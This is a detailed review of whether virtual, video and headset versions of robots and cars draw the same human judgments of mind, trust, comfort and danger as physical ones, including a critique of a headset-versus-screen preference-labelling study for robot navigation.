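In the first experiment, 77 people recruited online saw a picture of the NAO robot with one of two descriptions. Both gave the same facts, but one presented the robot as having more of a mind than the other did. In the second, 62 people watched videos of NAO playing the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The "social" robot said "we", waved, nodded, praised good moves and looked back and forth between the player and the game. The "non-social" robot referred to itself in the third person, repeated the same phrases and looked only at the game. In the third, 99 students at Uppsala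 University read one of the descriptions and then played the puzzle with a physical NAO that behaved in either the social or the non-social way.

| Effect on mind perception, in standard deviations | Online | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Description suggesting more of a mind | 0.76 | about 0.24 |
| Social behaviour | 0.82 | about 0.24 |

The figures for the physical robot come from the published averages, which were 2.31 and 2.50 on a five-point scale for both comparisons. Neither effect was significant. If the effects had been as large as they were online, an ordinary test on 99 people would have detected each of them at least 95 per cent of the time. The results therefore suggest that the effects were smaller in person, but not that they disappeared, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for each runs from about −0.15 to 0.63.

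The paper's subtitle says that framing and behaviour influence mind perception "in Virtual but not Real-World Environments", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. When Wallkötter and colleagues pooled the experiments to test whether the effects differed between settings, neither interaction was significant (p = .069 for the description and p = .107 for behaviour). They call their explanation tentative and recommend a follow-up with more than 200 people.

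Their explanation is that the description has a large influence on people who see only it and a picture, because they have little other information. People who play a whole game with a robot learn about it in many ways, and each has less influence on their rating. The results fit this idea loosely. Among students who played with the non-social robot, the description raised the average rating from 2.15 to 2.48. Among those who played with the social robot, it made almost no difference (2.47 and 2.54), perhaps because they had already seen the robot wave and heard it say how much it enjoyed the game.

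The experiments differed in other ways, though. The online participants watched for a few minutes, while the students played. The researchers also removed all online participants who failed an attention check, including 170 of the 232 people in the video experiment. Those who remained may have been unusually good at noticing how the robot behaved.

Wallkötter and colleagues argue that age, gender and technical background cannot explain the discrepancy, because none of these correlated with the students' ratings of the robot's mind. But the people who watched the videos were 39 on average, while nearly all the students were in their twenties, so the students' ratings could hardly reveal an effect of age.

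If the explanation is right, a video will make any single feature of a robot look more important than it is in person. A designer might then add many waves and compliments to a robot that its users barely notice once they are busy working with it.

As a similar check, the Linz researchers gave people one of two introductory tutorials before the game. The effects of the tutorials replicated only partially between the physical and virtual versions. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it sounds, because partial replication could often occur even if the effects transferred perfectly. Suppose each tutorial went to half of the people in each setting, and the choice of tutorial changed a rating by 0.7 standard deviations in both. A test would find the effect 78 per cent of the time among the 61 people with the physical robot and 59 per cent of the time among the 39 with the virtual one, so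 it would be significant in exactly one of the two settings about 45 per cent of the time.

The opposite claim, that an effect is the same in both settings, is just as hard to establish. The tutorials' effect would have had to change by about 1.15 standard deviations for the Linz experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. That is twice the figure for a simple difference between the settings, because the test compares two differences, each based on half-sized groups. Confirming relative validity therefore usually takes many more people than confirming absolute agreement on one robot, at least when separate people judge each version.

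An effect did carry over in *Virtual-reality as a Simulation Tool for Non-humanoid Social Robots* (Sadka, Zuckerman and colleagues, 2020). The robot was a small ball that rolled over a larger dome. People tended to read the movement as a greeting when the ball rolled into view towards them, and as avoidance when it rolled away behind the dome. Thirty-eight students walked into either a real room or a virtual copy of it, turned to face the robot, watched one movement and left. Each student saw both kinds of movement, on separate visits.

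The two movements had very different effects on the ratings in both rooms, and none of the four interactions between movement and room was significant. Sadka and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors for these interactions. For negative impressions, such as being ignored, the data were 3.7 times as likely without an interaction as with one, which is moderate evidence that the effect was the same in both rooms. For how likeable the robot seemed, the data were only about 1.4 times as likely without an interaction, which is too weak to support either conclusion. The researchers nevertheless treated all four results as support for a match between the rooms, because no Bayes factor reached 3, the usual threshold for evidence of an interaction.

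Their result and the NAO result may have the same explanation. The ball's movement was the only thing to judge in both the real and virtual rooms, so nothing else in the real room could weaken its effect. The difference between a greeting and a snub is also much larger than the difference between two descriptions of the same robot. A simulation may be safest for comparing designs that differ obviously and that people will encounter briefly, with nothing else to do, but robots at work seldom meet those conditions.

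### Guarding servers on foot and on a screen

Dallas and colleagues gave participants several other tasks. Fourteen people worked in real campus buildings and 14 used the virtual twin. Both groups had to protect servers in two buildings from "hackers" and overheating. Robots patrolled the server rooms, sent an alert when they saw a hacker, and streamed video to a central monitoring room. Participants had to get within a metre of a hacker to stop them. They could cool a server remotely from the monitoring room until it reached 80°C, after which they had to go to it. Each person played three 15-minute rounds.

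Trust scores did not differ significantly between the two groups, as the researchers had predicted because Plomin and colleagues had found the same with their gallery guide. The researchers also tested awareness of the situation by pausing the game and asking what was happening and what would happen next, and again found no significant difference (p = .22). The two groups protected the servers about equally well.

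Presence scores did not differ significantly either (p = .61), which is a reason to be wary of the other matches. Half of the participants walked around actual buildings, while the rest steered a figure on a screen. If a questionnaire about the sense of being in a place cannot distinguish these groups, either the groups were too small or the questionnaire does not measure presence.

Yet the two groups approached the task differently. In the real buildings, most people made the monitoring room their base, watched the screens and went out when they had to. People using the simulation more often patrolled and tried to guess where the next hacker would appear. Both groups could use the monitoring room, but walking between buildings is tiring only in reality.

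This did show up in the workload questionnaire, which people filled in after each round. In the last round, physical demand was higher in the real buildings (p < .001) and mental demand was higher on the screen (p = .004). Both differences remain significant after correcting for testing six aspects of workload. Overall workload was also higher in the real buildings in the last round (p = .046), but not significantly so across all three rounds (p = .17). The overall score combines physical and mental demand, so opposite differences in the two can offset each other.

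Part of the mental demand may have come from the controls. The researchers set the on-screen figure to each person's normal walking speed, which they had measured, but several people complained that it was painfully slow, and one called its speed "atrocious". They may have underestimated the speed, as drivers do in simulators. People who feel too slow to reach a server in time have to plan further ahead.

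The different strategies could also explain why the two groups gave different reasons for trusting the robots. Someone who spends the session in the monitoring room sees the robots mostly through video feeds, and might naturally call them security cameras. Someone out on patrol gets alerts from them that are either right or wrong, and may well think of them as assistants. If so, people's view of the robots depended on what they were doing, which depended partly on how tiring it was to walk. Fixing this would require making walking in the simulation tiring, for example with a treadmill, rather than improving the graphics. Here people may have been judging different parts of the robots' work, unlike in the lane-departure study, where equal ratings may have hidden different weights on the same features.

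Dallas and colleagues report another difference of this kind. On screen, people who were more aware of the situation protected the servers better. In the real buildings, this relationship was not significant, perhaps because people based in the monitoring room depended more on how fast they could walk. But each analysis covered only 14 people, so one unusually alert or fit participant could have changed the result.

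The evidence that participants' reasons differed between the settings has its own weaknesses. The two coders knew which setting each transcript came from and were looking for contrasts. They also coded all the transcripts from the real buildings first, so the categories they formed from those could have shaped what they noticed in the others. Mixing the transcripts and removing references to walking or to the screen would have reduced both problems.

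Even so, people who had used the simulation were willing to trust the robots with sensitive information, while people in the real buildings were unwilling to trust them with it fully. The questionnaire scores did not show this reluctance. An organisation that relied on the simulation could easily conclude, wrongly, that its staff would let such robots guard their data.

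## Reward models trained on headset and screen preferences

De Heuvel and colleagues tested whether collecting people's preferences in a headset or on a screen changes how a robot trained on them drives. Volunteers chose between the same robot runs in a headset and in two kinds of video, and the researchers trained a separate policy on the choices from each interface. They conclude that the interface changes people's preferences and, through them, the robot's behaviour. Both conclusions are plausible, but the experiment can't rule out that the differences arose because people often answer the same question differently the second time.

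### The same 25 pairs in three views

The kind of policy they used takes the same route every time it faces the same scene, so one policy can't supply two runs to choose between. De Heuvel, Seiler and Bennewitz (2024), in *EnQuery*, had dealt with this by training four policies to behave differently. They trained one policy to reach a goal without hitting anything, made four copies, and trained the copies further with an extra term in the quantity that training minimises:

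extra term for copy i = −κ × α × Σ (aᵢ − aⱼ)².

Here aᵢ is the copy's speed and steering command, aⱼ is the command another copy would give in the same situation, and the sum covers the other three copies. The minus sign makes training favour commands that differ, and the constant κ sets how strongly. If κ is too large, the robot often fails to reach the goal. The factor α falls from 1 at six metres from the goal to about a quarter at the goal, so the four routes spread out and then come back together.

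For the interface study, two of the four policies drove the simulated robot, a Turtlebot, from the same start to the same goal past boxes and one standing person. The researchers discarded runs that hit something or crossed their own path, and kept 500 pairs of runs. Each of the 31 volunteers, whose average age was 25, judged a random 25 of these pairs in each of the three interfaces, for a total of 31 × 25 × 3 = 2,325 labels.

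In the headset, volunteers stood where the simulated person was. The first-person video showed the scene from the same spot, with the camera turning to follow the robot. The top-down video showed the whole route, with a wooden mannequin marking the person's position. Volunteers used the three interfaces in random order, and in each one they had to choose between two runs without replaying either.

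The two runs had the same start and goal, which makes them easier to compare. But they differed in several other ways, including length, speed, curvature and distance from the person, so a label doesn't show which difference mattered.

### How much disagreement noise would produce

On average, volunteers gave the same label in the headset and the top-down video for 69.2 per cent of pairs. The figure was 68.6 per cent for the headset and the first-person video, and 67.0 per cent for the two videos. Random labels would match for 50 per cent. De Heuvel and colleagues conclude that preferences change between interfaces and that anyone collecting a dataset should use only one.

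However, nobody judged the same pair twice in the same interface, so the experiment has no measure of retest agreement to compare these figures with. Suppose each volunteer has a stable preference in every pair, which the interface does not affect, and each label matches that preference with probability q. If the errors are independent, two labels agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)².

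With q = 0.81, this gives

0.81² + 0.19² = 0.656 + 0.036 = 0.692.

If labels matched a stable preference 81 per cent of the time, the headset and top-down labels would agree on 69 per cent of pairs even if the interface had no effect. Match rates of about 80 and 79 per cent would produce the other two agreement figures. The reward model also includes this kind of inconsistency, because choices are partly random under the Bradley–Terry formula. When two scores differ by about 1.45, the formula predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring option 81 per cent of the time.

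The headset doesn't stand out among the three interfaces either. If it had changed people's preferences in a way that neither video did, labels from the two videos should have agreed with each other more than with the headset labels, but they agreed slightly less. Because only two labels are possible, the published figures imply that volunteers gave the same label in all three interfaces for about 52 per cent of pairs, while the headset label differed from the other two in 15 per cent, the top-down label in 16 per cent and the first-person label in 17 per cent. Noise alone would make those last three shares roughly equal, but so would each interface changing preferences in its own way.

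De Heuvel and colleagues also point to how much agreement varied between volunteers. With only 25 pairs each, the volunteers' agreement rates would have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points even if everyone were equally consistent. The observed standard deviations were 9.6 points for the headset and top-down video, 11.8 for the headset and first-person video, and 14.2 for the two videos. The last is clearly larger than chance predicts, but that could be because some volunteers paid more attention than others.

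### Retest agreement in other experiments

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers need to repeat items to tell stable preferences from answers people make up on the spot. They note that in the most widely used datasets for training chatbots, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. In a dataset that included repeats, one person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

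*FARPLS* (2024), a paper on software for labelling videos of a robot arm moving cans, reports how often people gave the same label when they saw a pair of videos again. Each participant labelled 105 different pairs and, after every ten or so, relabelled an earlier one, for ten repeats in all. The 21 people who used ordinary side-by-side video gave the same label 79 per cent of the time on average. Another 21, whose software also highlighted key moments and differences, did so 89 per cent of the time.

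If retest agreement in the interface study was also 79 per cent, noise alone cannot explain an agreement of 69 per cent between interfaces. Call the retest agreement R, and suppose that moving from the headset to the top-down video reversed a share f of people's stable preferences. Labels for the unaffected pairs still agree with probability R. Labels for the reversed pairs agree only if exactly one of them is an error, which has probability 1 − R. So

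0.692 = (1 − f) × R + f × (1 − R),

which rearranges to f = (R − 0.692) / (2R − 1).

| Retest agreement within one interface | Share of preferences reversed between headset and top-down video |
|---|---|
| 69% | 0% |
| 79% | 17% |
| 89% | 25% |
| 100% | 31% |

The interface may therefore have reversed anything from none to almost a third of people's preferences, depending on the retest agreement, which nobody measured. It was probably below 89 per cent, since the volunteers had no software to help them. It may even have been below 79 per cent, because they watched the two runs one after the other without replays and had to compare the second with their memory of the first, while people labelling the robot arm could watch both videos at once.

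Agreement can be even lower when people judge something less concrete. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and chose the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. They repeated 74 per cent of the choices they had first called strong, but only 59 per cent of those they had called slight. Choices between chatbot answers are weak evidence about choices between robot paths, and three days is much longer than the hour the robot study took. But slight preferences are probably common when both robots reach the goal without hitting anyone, and a label that records only A or B doesn't distinguish them from strong ones.

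The volunteers also saw every pair three times within that hour. If they got bored, or worked out what they liked as they went, their later labels would differ from their earlier ones for reasons unrelated to the interface. Random ordering stops these changes from favouring one interface on average, but they can still lower the agreement between the two.

The researchers knew that reliability mattered. *EnQuery* ended with a plan to study its "test reliability" with users, and the researchers used a common start and goal partly to improve reliability. Showing five of the 25 pairs twice in each interface would have lengthened the experiment by a fifth and produced 465 repeated labels, probably enough to distinguish a retest agreement of 79 per cent from one of 69 per cent.

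### Shorter and straighter paths on screens

The direction of the disagreements is better evidence that the interface matters. When volunteers chose differently in the headset and on a screen, the run they chose on the screen tended to be shorter and straighter, and sometimes passed closer to the person. They also tended to choose straighter runs in the top-down video than in the first-person one. Random errors alone, if equally common in every interface, should not produce a consistent direction.

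De Heuvel and colleagues did not test whether these tendencies were statistically significant, because they had not controlled how the two runs in a pair differed. They compared six properties of the runs across three pairs of interfaces, so some differences would appear by chance. Several of the properties, such as length and duration, are also correlated, so they aren't independent evidence.

Even if people do tend to choose shorter paths on screens, their preferences may not have changed. Suppose everyone prefers a wider route to a shorter one in every interface, but they choose it 85 per cent of the time in the headset and 75 per cent of the time on a screen, where they find the robot harder to judge. They will choose the wider route only in the headset for 0.85 × 0.25, or about 21 per cent of pairs, and only on the screen for 0.15 × 0.75, or about 11 per cent. In nearly two-thirds of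 the disagreements, they will therefore choose the shorter path on the screen. The interfaces would agree on 67.5 per cent of pairs, close to what the researchers found.

Volunteers reported more confidence in their headset judgments than in those from either video, which fits this explanation. But confidence is a weak guide to consistency. In *FARPLS*, one group was clearly more consistent than the other, yet their confidence did not differ significantly. The agreement figures in the interface study also suggest that any difference in consistency was small. If noise were the only cause of disagreement, they would imply that labels matched a stable preference about 82 per cent of the time in the headset, 80 per cent in the top-down video and 79 per cent in the first-person video. The screen judgment would then favour the shorter path in only about 55 per cent of disagreements, so a strong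 tendency towards shorter paths on screens would need another cause.

One likely explanation is that people notice different things in the two displays. The view from above makes the shape of the route obvious, and a wide detour around a mannequin may look like a waste of time. In the headset, the robot approaches the volunteer's own body, so a detour looks considerate. Another possibility, based on the argument by Ghafouri and colleagues, is that many volunteers had no settled preference between two harmless routes and chose based on whatever the display made easiest to see. In that case, the interface would have helped create the preference.

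### From labels to three policies

De Heuvel and colleagues divided the labels by interface, which left 775 for each, and fitted three reward models. Each is a neural network that scores the robot's speed and steering at every moment, given the positions of the goal, the person and nearby obstacles. They trained the networks so that the sums of these scores over whole runs predict the labels, which they pooled across all 31 people.

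A robot trained only on these scores might never bother to reach its goal. The researchers therefore mixed each reward model with the ordinary task reward, which pays the robot for arriving and penalises collisions, delay, jerky movement and paths that cross themselves:

reward = 0.2 × preference score + 0.8 × task reward.

The preference score and the task reward have different ranges, so a weight of 0.2 doesn't give preferences a fifth of the influence. The preference score runs from −1 to +1, so after weighting it can add or subtract at most 0.2 per step. The task reward runs from −10 to +20, so after weighting it can add up to 16 in a single step, though its extremes come from rare events such as reaching the goal. If people's labels made one route score 0.1 higher than another at every step, that route would earn about 0.2 × 0.1 × 50 = 1 extra point over a typical run of about 50 steps.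 That is enough to influence the choice between two routes that both reach the goal, but not enough to justify a route that doesn't reach it.

The researchers then trained one policy with each mixed reward and a fourth without preference labels. They tested all four in simulation, averaging the results over 1,000 runs in random scenes.

| | Headset labels | First-person video labels | Top-down video labels | No preference labels |
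|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average closest distance to the person | 1.33 m | 1.28 m | 1.20 m | 1.25 m |
| Path length | 4.9 m | 5.4 m | 4.9 m | 4.9 m |
| Time | 9.6 s | 11.0 s | 9.7 s | 9.8 s |
| Area under the path (larger means less direct) | 2.2 m² | 3.4 m² | 1.8 m² | 2.1 m² |
| Runs ending in a collision | 5.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 5.2% |

The headset policy kept 8 cm farther from the person than the policy without preference labels, and the top-down policy came 5 cm closer. De Heuvel and colleagues say these differences support their hypothesis that the interface affects the trained robot. They judge that the headset policy best balances efficiency and safety, and that the first-person policy is overly cautious. The collision rates add little evidence, because differences of less than one percentage point could easily be chance even with 1,000 runs per policy.

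People watching from above preferred more direct routes, and the top-down policy, trained on their labels, drives the most direct ones. Volunteers also tended to prefer shorter, straighter runs in first-person video than in the headset, but the policy trained on their first-person labels takes the longest and least direct routes. Something other than the average preference must have affected it. One possible explanation is that scores add up over a run, so a reward model that gives mostly positive scores makes longer routes more rewarding. The result may also be due to chance variation in training.

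### One training run per interface

Training a policy involves a lot of chance because the network starts from random values and learns from random scenes. Training it again on the same labels produces a somewhat different policy. De Heuvel and colleagues describe one policy for each interface and report no repeated training. The 1,000 test runs measure precisely how those policies drive, but not how another policy trained on the same labels would.

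Without knowing how much retraining on the same labels changes the average distance, we can't tell whether the 13 cm gap between the headset and top-down policies reflects a real difference. If retraining changed the distance by 5 cm (one standard deviation), two policies trained on identical labels would differ by 13 cm or more about 7 per cent of the time. The study compared three such policies on many measures, so a gap like this would not be surprising. If retraining changed the distance by only 2 cm, the same gap would be strong evidence of a real difference.

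*EnQuery*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, shows that policies can differ a lot even when the judge's preference stays the same. It replaced human volunteers with a computer program that always preferred the run with the greater minimum distance from the person. Averaged over ten training runs per condition, the robot's closest distance to the person was 1.2 metres without preference labels, 3.2 metres with 15 labels and 2.1 metres with 60. Changing the set of labels therefore moved the robot by 1.1 metres, more than eight times the gap between the headset and top-down policies. The two studies' training methods were not identical, so retraining may not have had a comparable effect in the interface study.

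In the same experiment, a program's labels, based only on distance, made the robot stay much farther from people than the human labels did. The volunteers may have cared less about distance, or disagreed so much that their preferences cancelled out.

Repeating the training ten times per interface would show how much of the difference comes from chance in training. Another check would be to train policies on each of two random halves of the headset labels. If those policies differed from each other as much as headset policies differ from top-down policies trained on the same number of labels, there would be no reason to attribute the difference to the interface.

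### No physical robot

No volunteer judged a physical robot, so the study can show at most that labels depend on the medium, not which medium gives labels closest to those people would give a physical robot. Volunteers found the headset more immersive and more natural, and about 81 per cent ranked it the most useful of the three for rating the robot. These are reasons to expect better labels from the headset, but they are opinions about the equipment, and the researchers suspect that fun partly explains why so many people wanted to use it again.

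The headset labels may overstate how much room the volunteers would want from a physical robot. Objects in a headset tend to look nearer than they are, and in most experiments where people stopped an approaching robot, they kept a virtual robot farther away than a physical one. The estimated effect of this on a 1.2-metre stopping distance was 11 to 35 cm, while the headset and top-down policies differ by 13 cm. The top-down labels could therefore be more accurate about distance, even though the view from above is much less like meeting a robot. The volunteers did not judge the finished policies, so it is also unknown whether they would have preferred the one trained on their headset labels.

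Later work has not filled these gaps. *Learning Personalized and Human-Aware Robot Navigation*, De Heuvel's doctoral thesis (2026), includes the interface study and repeats its conclusion that the interface affects both the consistency of preferences and the trained policies. No other research group appears to have published results from the dataset.

The dataset would suit a physical test because it stores both paths, the robot's commands, and the positions of the person and the boxes for each pair. Researchers could lay out the same boxes on a real floor, have a physical Turtlebot drive the same two routes, and ask people which they prefer. If the same people also judged the pairs in a headset and on a screen, researchers could measure how often each kind of simulated label matches the physical one. Repeating some pairs in every setting would let them estimate how much of the mismatch comes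 from people judging the same pair inconsistently.

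## What the cases share and where they differ

The table lists 17 experiments in which people judged both a simulated and a physical machine. It leaves out the interface study by de Heuvel and colleagues, which had no physical robot. "None found" means that a difference was not statistically significant.

| Study | Judgment | Machine | Simulation | People | Did the order hold? | Did the level hold? | Shift in simulation |
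|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watts and Quimby, 1979 | Danger | Own car | Film | 60 on the road, 10 at the film | Mostly (79% of pairs) | Not tested | Unknown |
| Charlton and colleagues, 2014 | Danger | Car | Film | 14 on the road, 69 at the film | Mostly (about 79% of pairs) | Probably not | More danger |
| Starkey and Charlton, 2020 | Danger | Car | Film | 13 drivers, 10 passengers, 14 viewers | Partly | Not for drivers | More danger |
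| Daimler experiment, 2017 | Comfort | Self-driving car | Moving simulator, two set-ups | 28 on the track, 44 in the simulator | Yes, but one set-up exaggerated the gaps | In one set-up, none found | Less comfort in the other |
| Talsma and colleagues, 2023 | Motion sickness | Car | Moving simulator | 25 in both | Yes, but the gap shrank | No | Less sickness |
| *Portobello*, 2024 | Safety, driving quality | Car with a hidden driver | Laboratory simulator | 32 in both | Not tested | No | Safer, but worse driving |
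| Wei and colleagues, 2025 | Safety, performance | Steering assistance | Moving simulator | 22 in both | Not tested | None found overall | Weaker interventions |
| Li and colleagues, 2019 | Comfortable distance | Pepper robot | Headset | Volunteers | Not tested | No | Farther away |
| Ogi and colleagues, 2025 | Comfortable distance | Pepper robot | Headset | 9 in both | Not tested | No | Farther away |
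| Herzog and colleagues, 2023 | Comfortable distance, discomfort | Humanoid robot | Augmented reality | 32 in both | Not tested | Only for discomfort, none found | Farther away |
| Plomin and colleagues, 2023 | Trust, distance kept | Gallery guide | Headset, screen | 10 in each setting | Not tested | None found for trust | Farther away at first |
| Arunachalam and colleagues, 2026 | Comfort, social awareness | PR2 robot | Headset | 21 in both | Not reported | None found | None found |
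| Howey and colleagues, 2026 | Threat, safety | Order picker | Headset | 10 in both | For the worst path | Probably not | More threat |
| Weistroffer and colleagues, 2014 | Acceptability, safety | Assembly robot | Cave | Car-industry operators | Yes, for two layouts | None found | Perhaps more acceptance |
| Hümmer and colleagues, 2024 | Safety | Robot on a bench | Web browser | 13 at the bench, 16 online | Not tested | None found | None found |
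| Linz experiment, 2026 | Trust, attitudes | Cobot | Virtual reality | 61 physical, 39 virtual | Tutorial effects only partly | None found | None found |
| Dallas and colleagues, 2026 | Trust | Patrol robots | Screen | 14 in each setting | Not tested | None found | Different reasons |

### Order and level

Only seven of the 17 experiments give results for several roads, or several versions of a machine's behaviour, in both simulation and physical reality. In six of those seven, people in the simulation ranked the most obviously different roads or behaviours in the same order as in physical reality. The exception is Starkey and Charlton's experiment, in which film viewers' ratings did not clearly separate the easy roads from the others.

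Three of these successes are weaker evidence because the studies compared so few options. Weistroffer's operators compared two layouts and Talsma's passengers compared two driving styles, so a simulation that conveyed nothing would have produced the right order half the time. Howey's workers compared three paths, so chance would pick the right one as worst a third of the time. The probability of getting all three results by chance is one in twelve. The two road studies provide much better evidence because they compared 45 and 13 places.

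Levels matched between simulation and reality less often. They clearly differed for motion sickness and stopping distance, and probably differed for danger judged from film and threat felt in a headset. Most of the apparent matches come from questionnaires that people filled in after meeting a well-behaved robot, often in samples too small to detect a moderate difference.

The order of ratings should also survive better than their levels, because an error shared by every rating cancels when people compare two behaviours. Suppose a simulation adds one point to every average rating, plus a separate error for each behaviour with a standard deviation of half a point. The levels are then wrong by about a point, but only the separate errors can reverse the order of two behaviours. The difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.5, or about 0.71 points. If the errors follow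 a bell curve, the simulation will reverse two behaviours that are really half a point apart about 24 per cent of the time. This falls to about 8 per cent for a real gap of one point and about 0.2 per cent for two points.

This fits the 1979 road rankings, where every reversal involved places that were fairly close together. It also means that a matching ranking is weak evidence of transfer unless the researcher reports how different the behaviours were, since an engineer can usually predict without an experiment that people will dislike the most aggressive of three paths.

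### Shifts in both directions

People who stood still while a machine approached mostly reacted more strongly to the virtual version than to the physical one. They stopped the virtual Pepper earlier, kept the augmented-reality humanoid farther away and pressed the trigger for longer as the virtual order picker went past. In the five-person pilot by Grzeskowiak and colleagues, however, people stayed closer to the virtual robot than to the physical one.

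Drivers and passengers in simulators often shifted the other way, responding as if the car were safer. Bella's drivers went faster on easy stretches of the simulated road, and the drivers who encountered a gym ball showed no rise in heart rate in the simulator. *Portobello*'s passengers felt safer indoors. But the Daimler passengers found full-strength simulated lane changes less comfortable than real ones, so the direction of the shift varied even among the car studies.

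Several things differ between these experiments at once, and an explanation that works for one group often fails for another.

**Distance and speed.** Distance compression is the most convincing explanation for the results from people who stood wearing headsets. Howey's workers compared the virtual truck directly with the real one on scales where 3 meant no difference. Their average ratings were 2.3 for distance, meaning the virtual truck seemed closer, and 2.6 for speed, meaning it seemed slightly faster. They agreed with one another fairly well on both.

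The speed result is harder to explain. If a headset shrinks all distances by the same proportion, a truck should look slower, because it appears to cover less ground in the same time. The headset may have distorted speed in some other way, or the workers may have assumed that a frightening truck must have been fast. With ten people and an average so close to 3, the result could also be chance.

The discomfort ratings in the experiment by Herzog and colleagues seemed to support compression alone. But the ratings didn't differ between the large and small virtual robots either, even though people kept the large one farther away. The questionnaire may not have been sensitive enough to detect the kind of discomfort that makes people say "stop".

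Missing motion matters a great deal in car simulators, but it cannot explain why the virtual truck felt more threatening, because a person who stands still loses no bodily motion by putting on a headset. The Daimler experiment is the best test of its effect, because only the motion set-up differed between the two simulator groups. Missing motion also accounts for the milder sickness in Talsma's simulator, and perhaps for some of the fast driving in Bella's.

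If people relax because a simulated machine can't hurt them, they should perceive less risk in every simulation. The gym-ball experiment fits this explanation well, because the drivers' bodily measures differed between simulation and reality mainly when the ball appeared. However, a ball on a screen may also just look less solid.

The headset results do not refute this, since the truck's apparent closeness may have outweighed any reassurance. To separate these effects, researchers could have a physical robot drive exactly where its virtual copy appears, while the person sees only the copy. In other trials, the physical robot would stay parked, and the person would know this. The person would see the same thing each time, so any change in judgment would have to come from the physical robot's presence, including its sound unless the researchers masked it.

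**Novelty.** People who have rarely worn a headset may be jumpy at first, and the extra distance that Plomin and colleagues measured had mostly disappeared by the first painting. A shift caused by novelty should fade with practice, whereas one caused by missing motion should last or even grow, as the gap in motion sickness did. Most experiments are too short to tell which happens. Novelty also doesn't easily explain why standing people would become more fearful and drivers less so.

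**Active or passive role.** If being in control lowers perceived risk, as Starkey and Charlton's results suggest, that could explain why drivers' and bystanders' judgments shift in different directions. This explanation fits stop-distance experiments less well, because people there control the robot with a word and still keep the virtual robot farther away than the real one.

*Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot* (Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues, 2024) more thoroughly separated the effect of role (participant or viewer) from that of setting (laboratory or simulation). Forty people followed a small wheeled robot around a laboratory and then worked with it to examine artworks. Another forty did the same in a desktop simulation, steering a figure with the keyboard. Eighty more watched recordings, half of them from the laboratory and half from the simulation.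 Each viewer saw one participant's encounter from that participant's viewpoint, so the robot's behavior was the same for viewer and participant.

Neither the setting nor the role had a significant overall effect on discomfort. Each comparison had 80 people per group, which gave an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, so a large effect is unlikely. But average discomfort was only about 2 on a seven-point scale, and if people find a robot harmless in every version, we can't learn much about fear from their ratings.

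Whether people took part or watched did affect how competent they found the robot, but the direction depended on the task. When the task was to follow the robot, people who watched the laboratory recordings rated it as more competent than participants did (5.05 against 4.65). In the art task, participants rated it higher than viewers did (5.56 against 5.20, averaged over both settings). The robot and the people were the same in both tasks, so an engineer could not correct for even this difference in role by subtracting a fixed amount.

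One flaw in the comparison is that only the people who met the physical robot came to the laboratory, while everyone else took part online. Differences between that group and the others could therefore come from who the participants were or where they took part.

My overall reading of these explanations would be different for each kind of machine, and the evidence supports that.

Distorted distance is the most likely reason that people's judgments of a nearby robot shift between simulation and reality, and missing motion is the most likely reason for people riding in a car. The lack of real consequences in simulation probably lowers perceived risk in both cases, but only the gym-ball experiment comes close to isolating that effect.

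### What the reviews count

Reviews of this research cover many more experiments, but few of those experiments concern risk, comfort or acceptability. *Similarities and Differences between Immersive Virtual Reality, Real World, and Computer Screens* (Hepperle and Wölfel, 2023) collects 163 findings from 56 articles on human behaviour. Of these findings, 63 compared a headset with reality, and 33 of those showed no significant difference. Hepperle and Wölfel treat these 33 as similarities and conclude that headsets have potential as a platform for experiments.

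That count is much weaker support than it seems, because the experiments had an average of 28 participants. Suppose people's scores in a headset and in reality truly differed by half a standard deviation on every measure. An experiment with two groups of 14 would miss the difference about 75 per cent of the time. An experiment that tested the same 28 people in both settings, with their two scores correlated at 0.5, would miss it about 28 per cent of the time. The review contains similar numbers of each design, so about half of the findings would show no significant difference, which is close to the 52 per cent that Hepperle and Wölfel counted.

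This means we cannot tell from the count whether headsets match reality or are moderately wrong about everything. It doesn't prove that such differences exist, since real effects and sample sizes vary.

Hepperle and Wölfel also conclude that headsets are usually a better substitute for reality than screens are. They found fewer differences between headsets and reality than between headsets and screens. But neither comparison directly measures how far screens are from reality, and only three of the 56 articles compared headsets, screens and reality together.

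Pedestrian research has a similar gap. *Virtually the same?* (Schneider and Bengler, 2020) surveys 87 studies of pedestrians in virtual traffic, about two-thirds of which involved crossing a street. According to Howey and colleagues' summary, Schneider and Bengler advise caution about applying numerical results to reality, because many of the correlations were only moderate and few studies set out to test whether virtual results match real ones.

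Some researchers have since compared crossing decisions in real and virtual settings directly. In *Road crossing decisions in real and virtual environments*, Feldstein and Dyszak (2020) had 30 people decide whether to cross in front of an approaching vehicle. In *Pedestrian Crossing Decisions in Virtual Environments*, Schneider, Maruhn and colleagues repeated one procedure on a test track, in a Cave and in a headset. Crossing decisions are useful evidence about behaviour, but they mix perceived risk with impatience and judgments of speed, so two people can cross at the same moment even if one is terrified and the other is not.

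### Whether physical presence matters in itself

Social robotics researchers have argued for years about whether a robot has to be in the room. *The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015), a survey of 33 experiments, is the best general evidence that it does. (This is not the Li who studied Pepper.) People found robots more persuasive, viewed them more positively and performed better with them when the robots were physically present than when they appeared on a screen. People responded to a physical robot shown on a screen in much the same way as to a virtual character. Li therefore concludes that the robot's presence in the room matters, rather than its having a physical body.

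*The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* reports a book-moving experiment in which people greeted and cooperated with a humanoid robot both in person and over live video. They were more likely to carry out an unusual request when the robot was in the room, and Tsoi and colleagues note that they also gave it more personal space. The headset results on personal space were the opposite. A robot seen in a headset seems to enter the viewer's space and looks too close, which a robot on a video screen never does.

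In *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025) differ from Li in concluding that non-physical robots are viable alternatives to physical ones. They combined the results of experiments that compared the same robot in both forms, and found no significant average difference in how humanlike it seemed, how much it felt like a social actor, or how engaged people were.

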